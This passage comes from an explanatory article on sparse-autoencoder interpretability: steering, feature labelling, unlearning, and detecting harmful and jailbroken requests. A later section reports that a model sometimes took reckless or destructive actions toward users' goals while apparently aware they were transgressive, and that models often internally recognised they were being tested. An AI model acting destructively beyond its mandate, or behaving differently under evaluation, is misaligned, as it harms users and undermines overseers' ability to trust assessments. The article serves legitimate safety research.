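Suppose, for example, that a concept raises the activity of the first of two neurons, and irrelevant variation affects both equally. Subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives a perfect detector, with the direction (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activity would also lower the second neuron's activity, which the concept never does. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use an SAE's decoder directions for steering and its encoder only for detection.

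Stronger steering made every method worse at following the instruction. Wu and colleagues also suspect that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' low scores, since Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern particular words and miss more abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, steering towards it will fail even if the feature is a real part of the model.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation on the larger of the two models. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions by topic. For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens in each post that activated it, and used a threshold on that share to predict the post's tags. A feature received the label "baseball", for example, if it predicted that tag well. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that scored low on a test meant to predict steering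 ability, then kept the 50 best matches. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature by cross-validation.

For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. Leaving out the test of steering ability made the results only slightly worse. This is good evidence that a careful description of what activates a feature can predict how it affects the output.

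The comparison with LoRA is not direct, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The forum tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them. The results cover only the features that best matched a tag, so they do not show how many of the SAE's 131,000 features would behave as described. Jørgensen and Hansen also did not test two features together. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking an interpretation than for everyday control.

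### Removing concepts from image generators

Steering can also remove a concept, which researchers call unlearning. Successful unlearning stops the generator from drawing the concept without affecting its other images. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, list unlearning in diffusion models among the few promising uses of SAEs.

Changing one concept at a time is difficult if the concepts' directions overlap, as Bradley found in SDXL. The directions for an animal and an art style there typically have a cosine similarity of 0.3, so deleting all activity along one removes 0.3², or 9%, of the other concept's strength. For two animals with a similarity of 0.45, the loss is 20%. Adding a concept has a larger side effect. At a similarity of 0.3, adding one unit along one direction also adds 0.3 units along the other.

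These figures describe only the layer where the edit is made. The effect on the final image depends on later layers, which could correct the disturbance or amplify it. Researchers therefore need to compare complete images, including images of related concepts they did not intend to change.

### Features as detectors

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features can detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a detector using only a few features to work well on unfamiliar data, because it can rely on fewer accidental differences between the training examples.

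They trained detectors on 4,046 requests, some of them disguised by jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 3,850 test requests came from other collections and included new jailbreaks, as well as requests that only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

A linear probe, which uses all of the activity, ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 99.9% of the time, even on this new data. No single SAE feature did as well. Detectors with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the probe on new data, the opposite of what the team had expected.

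The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activity rebuilt by the original SAE, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on new data. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the drop on new data to 0.039.

The features were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. One of the best features at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of SAE detectors on many datasets, found similar data problems using simpler methods. Adding SAE detectors to a set of other detectors did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*,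 the researchers recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such experiments do not test whether an SAE has found a model's concepts. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a detector built from a few understandable concepts will not necessarily generalise. For example, if harmful intent is a mixture of 50 concepts, a detector with five features would miss most of them even if the SAE represented all 50 correctly. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of explanation possible, but still see the gap as evidence against SAEs as practical tools.

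Marks sees more promise in cases where researchers know that a model relies on an unwanted cue but have no data that isolate it. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier that predicted people's professions. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but members of the team still released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year.

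### Assessing Claude Mythos before release

Developers already use features to assess new models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an analysis of "transgressive action" features and of the internal activity behind destructive actions.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the card, Anthropic trained an SAE at about two thirds of the model's depth. Its features had descriptions such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradient attribution to find which features influenced the model's actions. They also steered the model and used a second system that describes activity in words but can invent details. According to *Section 4b* of the summary, Anthropic monitored samples from training with features for deception, distress, evaluation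 awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task).

Gradient attribution usually multiplies a feature's activity by the rate at which the output changes with that activity. This is much faster than removing every feature in turn, but it does not separate interactions from individual effects. In the refusal example with both features on, it assigns 7 to each, just as removing them separately does. It is therefore a good way to choose which features to intervene on, but it cannot replace the intervention.

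In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. An active feature alone would be weak evidence of this awareness, because the feature could also activate on text about broken rules without affecting the model's decision.

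*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher meant that the evidence connected this to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

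cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or by how much. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the activity that represents being tested, repeating the same tests and comparing the model's actions. As a control, they would also need to disturb the activity by the same amount in random directions, because any large disturbance can change behaviour.

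### A formal definition of a good explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) proposes general conditions for explaining a model by its parts. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies mappings and how they combine. It describes a model by a diagram D of components and connections, and a mapping ⟦·⟧ that assigns each component f the function ⟦f⟧ it computes.

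An interpretation consists of two further mappings. I_S assigns explanations to the components in the diagram, and I_C assigns explanations to the functions they compute. The two must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Interpreting a component as an "animal detector" fails this condition if the component's output depends only on colour. An interpretation that considers only the model's outputs is also inadequate, because it would give the same explanation for two models that produce the same outputs through different internal workings.

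Agreement is not enough, since calling every component "a mathematical function" would satisfy the equation. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that the explanation contain enough detail to reconstruct the component:

d(⟦f⟧, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

Here, I_C* turns an explanation back into a function, d measures how far that function is from the true one, and ε is the permitted error. Researchers can include interventions among the inputs they use to measure d. Someone who knew only that features A and B each raise the log-odds of refusal by 1 would predict log-odds of −2 for both together, but the true value is 4. Under this definition, that explanation fails for any ε below 6.

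Among the explanations that pass, the best is the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues estimate its length as

L(D) + Σ_f L(⟦f⟧) + L_int

The three terms are the numbers of bits needed to describe the connections, the components' functions, and the translation of those functions into human concepts.

A small classifier illustrates the first two terms. It has 64 inputs and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or connection in the diagram takes 16. Describing the classifier as a single component takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits. A version with separate components for animals and colours takes 1,824 bits, although the colour component still receives information from the animal pathway. Removing this connection reduces the total by another 80 bits, to 1,744. The change is acceptable only if the classifier still behaves the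 same way, within the permitted error, and explaining the components takes no more than 80 extra bits.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) distinguishes semantic compositionality, where a model behaves as though it combines parts, from syntactic compositionality, where its computation can be explicitly divided into parts. Correct answers on unseen combinations are evidence of semantic compositionality, but interpreting the model requires syntactic compositionality with parts that also mean something to a person.

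The 2026 definition makes disagreements about explanations more precise, but applying it to a large model would be difficult. The third term depends on who reads the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people tend to understand, such as sparse ones. This relies on the conjecture that humans can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour. Small errors can also accumulate. If the first of ten successive components has an error of 0.01 and each of the next nine doubles it, the final error exceeds 5. Accurate explanations of each component therefore guarantee an accurate explanation of the whole only if ε is zero or error growth is limited.

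### What trust requires

Relying on a decomposition in new situations requires more than a few successful interventions. The parts should reproduce the model's computation and recur when researchers repeat the analysis. Their effects, including joint effects, should be predictable. There should also be an account of whatever the parts leave out. Current methods measure these properties separately and to very different extents:

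| Requirement | What researchers measure now | What they rarely measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | reconstruction error; performance when only the selected parts remain active | whether intermediate steps match on unusual inputs |
| Recurrence | agreement between SAEs trained from different random weights | recurrence of the particular features used for steering or assessment |
| Predictable effects | concept expression, fluency and instruction-following after changing one feature | joint effects, and predictions for randomly chosen features |
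| Unexplained remainder | unexplained variance; loss of accuracy when a detector uses only the reconstruction | what the remainder causes the model to do |

The remainder can be larger than its share of the variance suggests. The TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 11% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error vector about a third as long as the activity's typical deviation from its average (√0.11 ≈ 0.33). Clamping adds this error back unchanged, so a steering experiment can succeed even if the error contains information that matters elsewhere. An RBM has no such remainder because its hidden units are part of the model itself.

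For a stricter test, researchers could select features at random, write down the expected effects of changing each one alone and of changing a sample of pairs, and then measure both intended and unrelated properties on new prompts. Repeating the test with a second SAE would show whether the predictions depend on one particular dictionary. Replacing the reconstruction error with the error from an unrelated text would show how much of the model's behaviour depends on what the features omit.
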